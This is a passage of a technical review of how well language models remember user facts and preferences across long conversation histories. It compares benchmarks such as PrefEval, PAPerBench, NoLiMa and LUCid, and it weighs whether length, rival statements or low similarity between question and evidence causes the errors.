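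Claude 3 Sonnet, given explicit preferences and no further prompting, followed 80% of them when the request came immediately afterward, 18% at 1,000 tokens and 8% at 103,000 tokens. Most of the drop came within the first 1,000 tokens, about two pages of text. The model could still find the preferences at 1,000 tokens, since it followed 99% of them when the researchers added a reminder to consider what the user had said earlier about their preferences.

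So the drop without a reminder mostly measures whether a model uses a preference without being prompted. The scores with a reminder are better evidence of whether it loses the preference. With the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 99% at 3,000 tokens to 55% at 103,000, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 92% to 32%.

With the reminder and 103,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet followed preferences about equally often however the user had expressed them: 55% of those stated explicitly, 55% of those revealed by choices and 56% of those mentioned in passing. If misreading were the main problem, the model should have followed a much larger share of the explicit ones. This favours the view that length causes the failures, at least for that model.

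Zhao and colleagues also tested some later models, but only on the roughly 56 restaurant questions. The table gives the share of replies that followed the preference.

| Model | 3K tokens | 3K, with reminder | 103K tokens | 103K, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |
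| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

With so few questions, differences of ten points mean little, but most of the differences here are much larger. With a reminder, five quite different models scored nearly the same at 3,000 tokens but ranged from 5% to 98% at 103,000. The score of one of them, o1-preview, did not fall. A longer history therefore doesn't necessarily make a model lose preferences, though it did make most of the models of 2024 and early 2025 lose some.

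Much of the problem doesn't show up in multiple-choice tests. At 103,000 tokens without a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet got 49% right when it picked one of four options, but 8% when it had to write the reply itself. Guessing and the hint in the right option may account for some of the difference.

More text does not always hurt, and training can reduce the harm when it does. Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often when the user stated others later in the conversation, even on unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a series of preferences leads the model to treat them all as constraints on its answers. They also trained the small model Mistral 7B on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. The model followed preferences much better at 70 turns when its training examples had ten turns of filler than when they had fewer.

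### PAPerBench: more text about the same person

A newer test, from *Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026), covers lengths from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. It uses about 2,000 invented people from the public collection that Jiang and colleagues used for PersonaMem-v2. Qwen3-235B wrote out each person's preferences and requirements, then extended the text in repeated rounds to reach the longer lengths. It also inserted phone numbers, addresses and other private details.

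For each person, the tested model sees this background, a vague request, and five candidate responses. The right one fits the request and all the preferences. Each of the others has one flaw: it drops a requirement, ignores the background, adds an invented detail, or is badly organised. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | 1K tokens | 32K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
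| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 76.8% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 37.1% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 26.5% | 28.5% | 8.4% |

The three strongest models lost between 17 and 21 points over the full range of history lengths. Gu calls the decline monotonic, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at 64,000 tokens than at 32,000. The test has only 156 instances at each length from 64,000 tokens up, so a score near 60% could easily be off by eight points either way. The overall fall is too large to be chance, but the changes from one length to the next are uncertain.

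Scores also fell on questions about private details, such as how many phone numbers appear in the text. GPT-5.2 went from 63.2% at 1,000 tokens to 53.8% at 128,000, and scored 51.7% on a smaller set at 256,000, the only test at that length. Counting phone numbers requires a pass over the whole text and has little to do with remembering a user, so these figures are weaker evidence about whether a model would remember the allergy.

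PAPerBench controls fewer variables than PrefEval. Its added text is about the same person and was generated by the same model as the original preferences, so longer inputs also contain more text that resembles the evidence.

The kinds of error also fit the view poorly. Gemini 3 Flash got about 21 of every 100 questions wrong at 1,000 tokens and 42 at 128,000. If it were forgetting what the user had asked for, it should have chosen more responses that dropped a requirement. Instead, those fell from about 15 to 12 in every 100 questions, while badly organised responses rose from 3 to 20. Even at the longest setting, it chose responses that ignored the background altogether only about 1 time in 100.

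This could be consistent with forgetting. In Gu's example, the user is a developer who likes concise comparisons, and the badly organised option calls for both a concise answer and exhaustive technical detail. A model that had forgotten the user's preference might not detect the flaw. The error types can't show how often that happened.

### Is the loss built in?

Gu also argues that the loss follows from how these models work. Before a model produces its next token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token *i* a score *s*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

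αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The output is an average of the tokens' contents with these weights. Suppose a fixed number *m* of the *n* input tokens matter, and the scores of the relevant and irrelevant tokens each come from a fixed distribution. As *n* grows, the denominator grows in proportion to it, but the relevant tokens' part of the denominator does not. Their total weight, and with it their influence on the answer, shrinks towards zero roughly as 1/*n*.

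The proof is sound on its assumptions, but it concerns what happens as *n* goes to infinity, and how much this matters at 128,000 tokens depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose the peanut line has 20 tokens and each scores *d* higher than every other token. Its share of the weight is then

20e*ᵈ* / (20e*ᵈ* + *n* − 20)

At 128,000 tokens, the line gets half of all the weight if *d* is about 8.8. At a million tokens, *d* needs to be about 10.8, an increase of two points for nearly eight times as much text. Real models also have many layers of attention, each with several sets of scores, so a later layer can build on what an earlier one picked out. Models score almost perfectly on the simple needle test, which shows that they can keep enough weight on one sentence at these lengths when it is easy to recognise.

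The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect longer histories to make recall somewhat harder, but it does not show that a model with a window of 128,000 tokens must lose the fact about the allergy. o1-preview's score of 98% on PrefEval suggests that it need not.

### What is left of the gap in 2026

Newer models have closed much of the original gap on LongMemEval. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, tested three models on the S version with no history, with the whole history, and with only the evidence.

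| Model | No history | Full history | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low setting) | 17.6% | 84.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.0% | 68.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.0% | 58.6% | 73.4% |

None of the three models reached 90% with the whole history in the context window. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning switched off, and it scored 66.6%. But neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna ran at its low setting, so a leading model could well score above 90% now.

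GPT-5.6 Luna missed 44 questions because of the surrounding text, a third as many as GPT-4o missed for that reason two years earlier. It missed another 36 even when given only the evidence, so a shorter history would not have helped. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, now scores about as high on the full history as GPT-4o did in 2024, although the two studies used different judges.

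Other tests from 2026 also show strong models losing little. *MemLens* (2026) tests models on conversations that include images. As the history grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 54.1% to 52.0% and GPT-5.4's from 52.7% to 49.6%. With 789 questions, drops this small are hard to tell from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more, falling from 36.5% to 27.8%. In *MemOps* (2026), models generally did worse with a long history than with the evidence right beside the question, though the gap varied by model.

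Weaker models can still score very low at this length. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) reports a score of 22.2% on LongMemEval-S with full histories as input, against 78.0% when search software first picked out some passages.

The size of the loss depends on the kind of fact, even for a strong model. He and colleagues also tested models on a fifth of PersonaMem-v2, where users mostly reveal their preferences in passing. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 43.6% with the whole history and 69.7% with only the evidence, a gap of 26 points, compared with 9 on LongMemEval. Qwen3.6-27B had a gap of 27 points on PersonaMem-v2.

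Gaps of this size weaken the case that models find the facts in PersonaMem-v2 and only misread them. The gaps may come mainly from the user's other conversations, since Jiang and colleagues saw no significant gain from removing the code and mathematics. They are still upper estimates of how much the search lowers scores, and GPT-5.6 Luna got 30% of the questions wrong even when given only the evidence.

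## Whether length or rival statements do the damage

Neither Chroma's tests nor the gap on PersonaMem-v2 showed whether accuracy falls because a history is long or because a longer one contains more rival statements, which are passages that resemble the evidence but point to a different answer. If length is the cause, 100,000 tokens of algebra can make a model miss the peanut allergy of the person planning a train ride. If rival statements are the cause, the algebra is harmless, and the risk comes from passages such as a message in which the person's cousin asks for peanut brittle.

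### The case for length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to lengthen the input without changing anything else. They took short problems of four kinds (adding up variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming) and put filler between the information and the question in each. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler from essays, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

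Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7 points on every task. The researchers then blocked the models from attending to the filler but still counted its positions, so the models worked from the same text as in the short version, with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens |
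|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up variables | 97.0% | −50.0 points | 66.0% | −34.0 points |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 points | 64.5% | −15.1 points |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | −21.1 points | 53.8% | −11.8 points |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 points | 34.8% | −7.9 points |

Since the model could not see the filler, distraction cannot explain these losses, and Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts.

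Larger closed models, tested only with blank space as filler, mostly held up better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum of variables right at every length. On school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The Claude results are hard to trust because the paper gives two version numbers for the model and lists identical figures for two tasks. None of the four tasks involves a fact about a user, and the filler stops at 30,000 tokens.

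### Same length, different filler

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues the opposite from a simpler task. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu ran every question in four versions:

- the sentence alone
- the sentence inside neutral text, which was random numbers, random words or one sentence repeated
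- the sentence among other secret-code sentences, about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51
- the sentence inside neutral text that the model could not attend to

The three long versions had the same length, and the evidence sat at the same position in each.

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96–99% accurate with visible neutral text and 48–54% accurate with the same text hidden. When the surrounding text was other secret-code sentences, its accuracy was 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models also handled neutral text well, but Liu tested them only up to about 4,000 tokens. A fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

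These results weaken the evidence from the masking experiment, at least for looking up a fact. If 32,000 tokens of distance caused the loss, visible filler should cause it too. Liu attributes the loss to unfamiliar input rather than length, because hiding the filler leaves a jump in the position numbers that does not occur in training.

Liu's results support Du and colleagues' measurements. When Liu repeated the masked multiple-choice test on two other models, they lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 hidden tokens. The way models represent position may explain the loss. Most open models rotate each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that a change of distance alone can therefore reverse which of two tokens gets the higher attention score. In their diagnostics on 49 task settings, such reversals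 were mainly a weakness on reasoning tasks, while lookup tasks suffered more from a failure to tell neighbouring positions apart. This fits the pattern that calculation suffers at lengths where lookup does not.

So the question is still open for reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on multiple-choice questions with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when it was hidden text and 36.0% when it was blank space. Blank space lowered the score by far the most, though Du and colleagues chose it because it should distract least. Liu did not test visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens on these questions.

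### Rivals that make the question unanswerable

In Liu's rival condition, some of the added sentences give the river a different code, because there are only 51 nouns. These contradictions average about 3 at 2,048 tokens and 50 at 32,768. Liu describes nothing in the input that marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess, and with 50 contradictions the guess would be right about 2% of the time. The scores of 11–21% are therefore weak evidence of how well a model searches. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the damage, though. After a single contradiction, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the right code typically fell about fourfold, while an even split between two codes would only halve it.

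Sentences about other nouns, which have the same form as the evidence but don't contradict it, barely reduced accuracy. It stayed at 97–100% in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no contradiction. Longer inputs nearly always contained contradictions, so Liu could not measure the effect of similar form alone beyond that length.

In a personal history, the rival statement is usually one that a careful reader could tell apart from the evidence, such as somebody else's allergy. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to this. Every input had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. Exactly one record held the answer, and only the other 299 changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 100% when the other records were unrelated or covered the same subject area but a different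 attribute. When the other records had the same format as the right one but described different entities, Claude fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1 to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Records about entities with the same surname did less harm (100% for Claude and 98.3% for GPT-4.1).

On this evidence, a spreadsheet of forty wedding guests and their dietary needs would be more likely to make a model miss the user's peanut allergy than a story about someone whose name resembles the user's.

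### The evidence's share of attention

Liu starts from the same attention weights as Gu and writes the evidence's share of them as

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

where s* is the attention score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else.

Suppose the evidence scores 14 and 100,000 filler tokens each score 0. Then exp(14) is about 1.2 million, each filler token adds 1 to the denominator, and the evidence's share is 1.2 million out of 1.3 million, or 0.92. Adding one rival that also scores 14 lowers the share to 0.48, the same drop that 1.2 million more filler tokens would cause. With three such rivals, the share is 0.24.

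But the comparison depends on how much the evidence stands out. If the evidence scores only 10, the same filler already cuts its share to 0.18, and adding a rival statement lowers it only a little more.

| Score of the evidence | 100,000 filler tokens | Plus one equal rival | Plus three equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The same formula therefore produces both accounts. Rival statements cause the errors when the model recognises the evidence easily, and length causes them when the evidence barely stands out. A direct statement such as "I'm allergic to peanuts" probably belongs in the top row when the user asks about allergies. A side remark in an email draft may well belong in the bottom row when the user asks about snacks.

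Liu measured the share directly, in the eight attention heads (separate sets of attention scores) that focused most on the evidence in the short version. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the share explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 0.35, and then it failed quickly. These are correlations, because Liu did not change the share to see whether the answer changed. When inputs contained ordinary clutter but no conflicting codes, the share explained only 2–10% of the variation.

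Ghaffari and colleagues derive a related bound. If the rivals' scores vary at random, a longer text is more likely to contain one that scores very high. To stay reliable, a model has to raise the evidence's score roughly in proportion to the square root of log *N*, where *N* is the number of competing passages. Going from 100 competing passages to 10,000 would require a score about 1.4 times as high. On that analysis, added length does harm only when it adds competing passages.

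A real model has many heads and layers, so no single share describes it. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked open models to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for Berlin, even though that sentence offers no other answer. A sentence about the capital of France raised the score, though it looks far more like a rival. The researchers traced part of the harm to about ten heads, roughly 1% of each model's total. Blocking those heads from attending to the irrelevant text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

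### What unrelated text costs at 128,000 tokens

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison at the relevant lengths. It hid a passage containing the answer among filler and varied both the total length and the kind of filler. The filler was one short text repeated, random Wikipedia passages, or Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The table gives accuracy on 200 questions per cell, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

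| Model and question set | 4K, repeated text | 128K, repeated text | 128K, random passages | 128K, 10% on-topic, rest repeated text | 128K, all on-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 97.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 86.5% | 70.0% | 49.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
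| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 84.5% | 68.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

The first three rows support Liu. Llama's score barely changed with 128,000 tokens of repeated text, but replacing a tenth of that text with on-topic passages lowered the score by more than ten points. Replacing the remaining nine-tenths lowered the score by less than replacing the first tenth did, and the paper takes its title from this result.

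Measured attention scores account for this pattern. In the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the right passage outscored repeated text by 7 to 10 and on-topic passages by only 2 to 3. With the midpoints of these ranges and a 125-token passage, the formula gives the passage about 83% of the attention weight among 128,000 tokens of repeated text, 10% when a tenth of the filler is on topic, and 1% when all of it is.

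The last two rows show that unrelated text can also lower scores. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, random passages lowered Llama's score as much as on-topic ones did. On questions that need only one fact, random passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 40 points. Liu's neutral filler was numbers, unconnected words or one repeated sentence. Ordinary prose about other subjects is evidently harder for some models to ignore.

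Another experiment by Gao and colleagues also found that, when rival statements are present, shortening the input helps even if the rivals stay. They started with 131,000 tokens, one-fifth of them on topic, and removed only random passages, leaving all of the roughly 26,000 on-topic tokens in place. Accuracy rose steadily, which should not have happened if the on-topic tokens alone caused the loss. Down to 47,000 tokens, it rose about as much as when they removed on-topic passages from an input that had started with far more of them.

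*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test, in which two small models received the right passage and 19 others, about 1,500 tokens in all. When the other 19 were strong competitors, Phi-2's share of exact answers fell from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of them with weaker competitors of the same length raised the share to only 30.5%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. The four remaining strong competitors may have caused most of the remaining loss, or a model this small may struggle with 19 extra passages of any kind.

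### Stronger models lose less to plain filler

All of these open models are small or a few years old. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested newer ones on BABILong, which scatters short statements about people, places and objects through text from old books. The inputs were up to 32,000 tokens long. Arjmandi cut each input to a quarter of its length but kept all the statements.

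| Model | Full input | A quarter of the length, all statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |

The two strongest models showed no gain beyond what chance could explain, while the two weaker ones gained 8 to 10 points. Opus had plenty of room to improve, so something other than the book text caused its errors. The statements about other people are a possible cause, because they remained after the cut.

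Removing irrelevant text can also lower scores. On MRCR, the test with several identical requests in one long chat, the same kind of cut lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 11 points. When Arjmandi cut BABILong inputs from the middle without checking what was there, GPT-5.5 lost 61 points, because the cut almost always removed some of the statements. Careless cuts will make longer inputs appear to improve accuracy.

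### Three changes at once in MemOps

The tests described so far use codes, records and encyclopedia passages. *MemOps* uses conversations in which a user gives an assistant a fact, corrects it, asks the assistant to forget it, or reveals a preference through several clues. Each of its 2,006 questions comes in two versions. One puts the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens long, right before the question. The other cuts the same conversation into segments and spreads them through a history averaging about 61,000 tokens, well short of 100,000.

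| Model | Evidence beside the question | Evidence spread through a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 88.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.8% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 79.8% |

Scores fell for six of the seven models, by 6 to 19 points. DeepSeek's tiny gain may be noise in the GPT-4o judge's grading. Another possible reason is that models tend to repeat everything in a short input, including values the user has withdrawn.

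The drops resemble those a real assistant might show, but they cannot settle the dispute, because the long version differs from the short one in three ways. It adds some 58,000 tokens, mostly unrelated chats from UltraChat, separates pieces of evidence that belong together, and includes, on average, 5.7 inserted snippets that resemble the target fact without changing the right answer. Du and colleagues would expect the added length to matter, and Liu would point to the snippets. Separating the effects would require versions that add only the chats, only the snippets, or only the gaps between the pieces of evidence.

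### Code and mathematics as padding

Debugging and algebra used to pad a history rarely compete with a personal fact. A stack trace or a quadratic equation has little in common with a question about snacks. Of these studies, only the PersonaMem tests surrounded personal facts with code or mathematics, so the effect of such padding is partly inferred. But the results for unrelated filler suggest that such padding mainly tests whether a model can handle a long input, and much less whether it can pick one fact from many similar ones.

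That would explain why Jiang and colleagues saw no significant gain when they removed this padding from PersonaMem-v2, since they kept the user's other conversations, which contain the rival statements. The six models they tested would then behave like the stronger models on BABILong, which plain filler barely affects. Filler can hurt weaker models much more. Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 40 points to random Wikipedia passages, also lost about half its score on the first PersonaMem between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

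A model that passes with this kind of padding may therefore still fail on 128,000 tokens that are all about the user's life. LongMemEval is harder in this respect, because half its filler is sessions where the user talks about other personal matters.

Code does compete with facts about the user when it contains details about people. A user who builds a booking system for a restaurant may paste in test data that includes a sample guest with a name, a birthday and a field that reads "allergies: none". That field has the same form as a fact about the user, and this kind of similarity hurt Claude's performance in the test with 300 records. Math word problems cause the same trouble because they describe people who buy nuts, share cakes and take trains. Commit logs and timestamps can interfere with questions about when something happened, and a configuration file may hold the user's old city or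 time zone.

The padding also competes with the user's own facts when the question is about work. Suppose a user has said they want to move from Python to Rust, and the tester pads the history with Python debugging from somebody else's chats. The model can't tell that those sessions came from a stranger, so if the user asks which language to use for a weekend project, every one of them is evidence for the wrong answer. The padding can even change who the user appears to be. A retired nurse whose history is three-quarters Python errors looks like a programmer, and a model could reasonably recommend a coding podcast for her train ride.

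A tester can easily check whether the padding contains information about the user by asking the question with only the padding in the window. If the answers differ from those the model gives with no history, the padding does contain such information, and the test measures more than the effect of length.

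## Whether the fact resembles the question

How much a fact stands out also depends on the question. If the user with the peanut allergy asks "Do I have any allergies?", the question repeats a word from the email draft, and a current model will very likely find the line. If the user asks "Can I eat satay?", the words differ but the subject is the same, and a model that knows satay is usually made with peanuts can connect the two. The only link between the train ride question and the email is food. A request for a workout can have even less in common with the fact it depends on, such as the user's age, which may appear only in a remark in a chat about history.

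A passage can be relevant to a question without being similar to it. Search software measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then compares two lists by their cosine, which is close to 1 for near-identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. A passage is relevant to the user's task if knowing it changes what a good answer would be. A remark about a televised speech and a request for exercises have a similarity near 0, but the remark is relevant if it shows that the user is over 65.

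### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NOLIMA* (2025) introduced a needle test of the same name in which the question and the needle share almost no words. In one case, a sentence hidden in book text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to see that the sentence matters.

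Scores fell sharply when the question and the needle no longer shared words. At 32,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 98.5% of the questions that repeated the needle's own words, 56.2% of those that needed one step of outside knowledge, and 25.9% of those that needed two. Adding sentences that contained a word from the question but were irrelevant to the answer lowered scores further.

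NoLiMa tested twelve models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten scored less than half as high as they had on short inputs. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. On the ten hardest pairs of needle and question, the reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1%. Its early version, o1-preview, had followed 98% of the restaurant preferences in PrefEval at 103,000 tokens when reminded. The two tests differ in many ways, including that a food preference and a request for a restaurant share a subject, while the needle and question in the hardest NoLiMa pairs barely do.

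Those models are now old, but small open models still do badly. Qwen3-4B got 69% of *NOLIMA*'s questions wrong at 4,000 tokens and 96% wrong at 32,000, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026).

Larger models have improved a lot. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) reran part of the test on newer ones, using only needles about diet. In one needle, a character has been vegan for years. The easier question asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. The harder one asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model must know that brandade contains fish. They ran 16 cases for each question type and length, measuring length in characters (500,000 characters is roughly 120,000 tokens).

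| Model | Fish or milk named, 10,000 characters | Fish or milk named, 500,000 | Only the dish or drink named, 10,000 | Only the dish or drink named, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

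GPT-5 got everything right at both lengths. Gemini 3 Flash missed some of the harder questions even in a short text, so length was not its main difficulty. Its score ranged from 9 to 15 at intermediate lengths, which shows how noisy a test with 16 cases is. Sonnet 4.5 missed more facts as the text grew, and it missed more when the question was less similar to the planted fact. In a companion test, where the planted facts looked nothing like the filler, the same model scored between 93% and 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters.

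These diet needles are probably easier than the average NoLiMa needle. GPT-4.1 got 30 of 32 right at 500,000 characters, but it scored 64.7% on the full NoLiMa test at 128,000 tokens. A perfect score here does not mean GPT-5 would pass the full test.

### Proximity Advantage

Veganism and fish still belong to one subject. For *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) wanted a test in which the question and the evidence share no subject. They began by measuring how closely the two resemble each other in existing tests. Their measure, Proximity Advantage (PA), is the share of queries whose relevant sessions are closer to the query than a random session from the same history is.

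For query *i*, let *c*ᵢ be the average cosine similarity between the query and its relevant sessions, and *r*ᵢ the similarity between the query and one randomly drawn session that is not relevant. The margin is *m*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ, and

PA = (number of queries with *m*ᵢ > 0) / (number of queries)

Here is an invented example with four queries.

| Query | Relevant session | *c* | Random session | *r* | Margin |
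|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which airline did I say I prefer?" | Complaint about a flight | 0.40 | Algebra homework | 0.02 | +0.38 |
| "Find me a film for tonight" | Two chats about films, at 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.20 | Baking bread | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| "What should I take as a snack?" | Email about a team dinner | 0.12 | How squirrels store food | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| "Recommend a workout routine" | Chat about a speech the user saw live in 1963 | 0.03 | How muscles grow | 0.30 | −0.27 |

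Two of the four margins are positive, so PA is 50%. The size of a margin doesn't affect PA, so the airline query counts no more than the film query.

A PA of 50% means that similarity is no better than chance at telling a relevant session from a random one. Okite and colleagues computed PA for four existing tests and for their own. ImplexConv, the only one new to this report, is a 2025 test designed so that the evidence does not resemble the question.

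| Test | PA | Average similarity, random sessions | Average similarity, relevant sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | 98.7% | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| LongMemEval | 97.8% | 0.018 | 0.328 |
| PersonaMem | 91.2% | 0.071 | 0.319 |
| ImplexConv | 61.1% | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| LUCid | 51.2% | 0.099 | 0.115 |
| LUCid, hard subset | 22.1% | 0.091 | 0.019 |

Okite and colleagues conclude that similarity search alone can largely solve the first three. This slightly overstates the case, because PA compares the evidence with only one random session. At LongMemEval's rate, an average of about one session would outrank the evidence in a standard history of roughly 50 sessions, and about 11 would in a history of 500. PA also measures only whether the search can find the session, not whether a model understands it. Models do badly on PersonaMem despite its high PA, so a lack of resemblance cannot be the main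 reason for their errors there.

LUCid's own PA of 51.2% averages two very different groups of queries. The hard subset has 895 queries, and the figures imply a PA of about 76% on the other 1,041.

### How LUCid builds a history

The right answer to each of LUCid's 1,936 queries depends on the user's age group, country, religion or culture, health, professional field, or preferred writing style. The user never states the fact directly. For example, a query about sports for heart health comes with a history in which the user remembers watching Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech live on television. The speech was in 1963, so the user is now at least in their sixties, and the answer should favour low-impact sports such as swimming.

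Okite and colleagues built each history in four steps:

1. They wrote the query or adapted it from real chat logs and earlier tests. PersonaMem supplied 561 health queries.
2. For each fact, such as "the user is a teenager", they collected a group of sessions on varied topics that reveal it indirectly. Some came from real logs. They edited others, for instance by replacing American shops with Nigerian ones, and had a language model write the rest.
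3. They inspected more than 10,000 logged sessions by hand and kept about 700 that reveal nothing about the person.
4. From the group of relevant sessions they took the one *least* similar to the query, and from the 700 they took the sessions *most* similar to it. Queries about professional field and writing style got five relevant sessions, because no single one is enough.

The benchmark comes in versions of 30, 50, 200 and 500 sessions, or about 47,000, 64,000, 270,000 and 620,000 tokens. The largest version uses over two-thirds of the 700 sessions in the filler pool, so picking the most similar ones makes less difference than in the smaller versions. Okite and colleagues intend that version mainly for future systems, and their experiments stop at 200 sessions.

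The hard subset consists of all the queries about age, country and religion, where the revealing session is usually on a completely different topic.

### Search that does worse than chance

On the 200-session version, software that ranks whole sessions by similarity put a relevant one among its first five results for 26.9% of all queries. On the hard subset, it did so for only 6 of 895 queries (a recall of 0.0067), while drawing five sessions at random would have found a relevant one for about 2.5%. Similarity search does worse than chance here because the filler resembles the query more than the evidence does, as the PA of 22.1% implies.

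Better embeddings did not help much. Okite and colleagues tried six embedding models. On the hard subset, the relevant session appeared in the first ten results for between 0.8% and 5.8% of queries, compared with 5% expected by chance. Across all queries, recall in the first ten results was 86.6% when the evidence was closer to the question than the filler by the largest margin, and between 2% and 7% when the filler was closer.

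They suggest that training causes this. Embedding models typically learn by minimising

*L* = −log [ exp(sim(*q*, *z*⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*q*, *z*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where *q* is a query, *z*⁺ is a text that belongs with it, the sum runs over *z*⁺ and a set of other texts, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls *q* towards *z*⁺ and pushes it away from the rest. For Contriever, the model behind the session search, *z*⁺ is another passage from the same document as *q*. The model therefore learns that texts belong together when they share a topic, and a remark about a speech ends up among the texts it has learned to push away from a question about exercise. This is a hypothesis, and no experiment in the paper changes the training to test it.

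It also cannot be the whole explanation, because rerankers fail too. A reranker is a model that reads the query together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates, so it can use more than the distance between two embeddings. One reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, did succeed on Banerjee and colleagues' diet needles, putting the needle first every time. In a text of a million characters, when the question named fish or milk, embedding search had to return 104 of 5,671 passages to be sure of including the needle, and word-matching search had to return 307.

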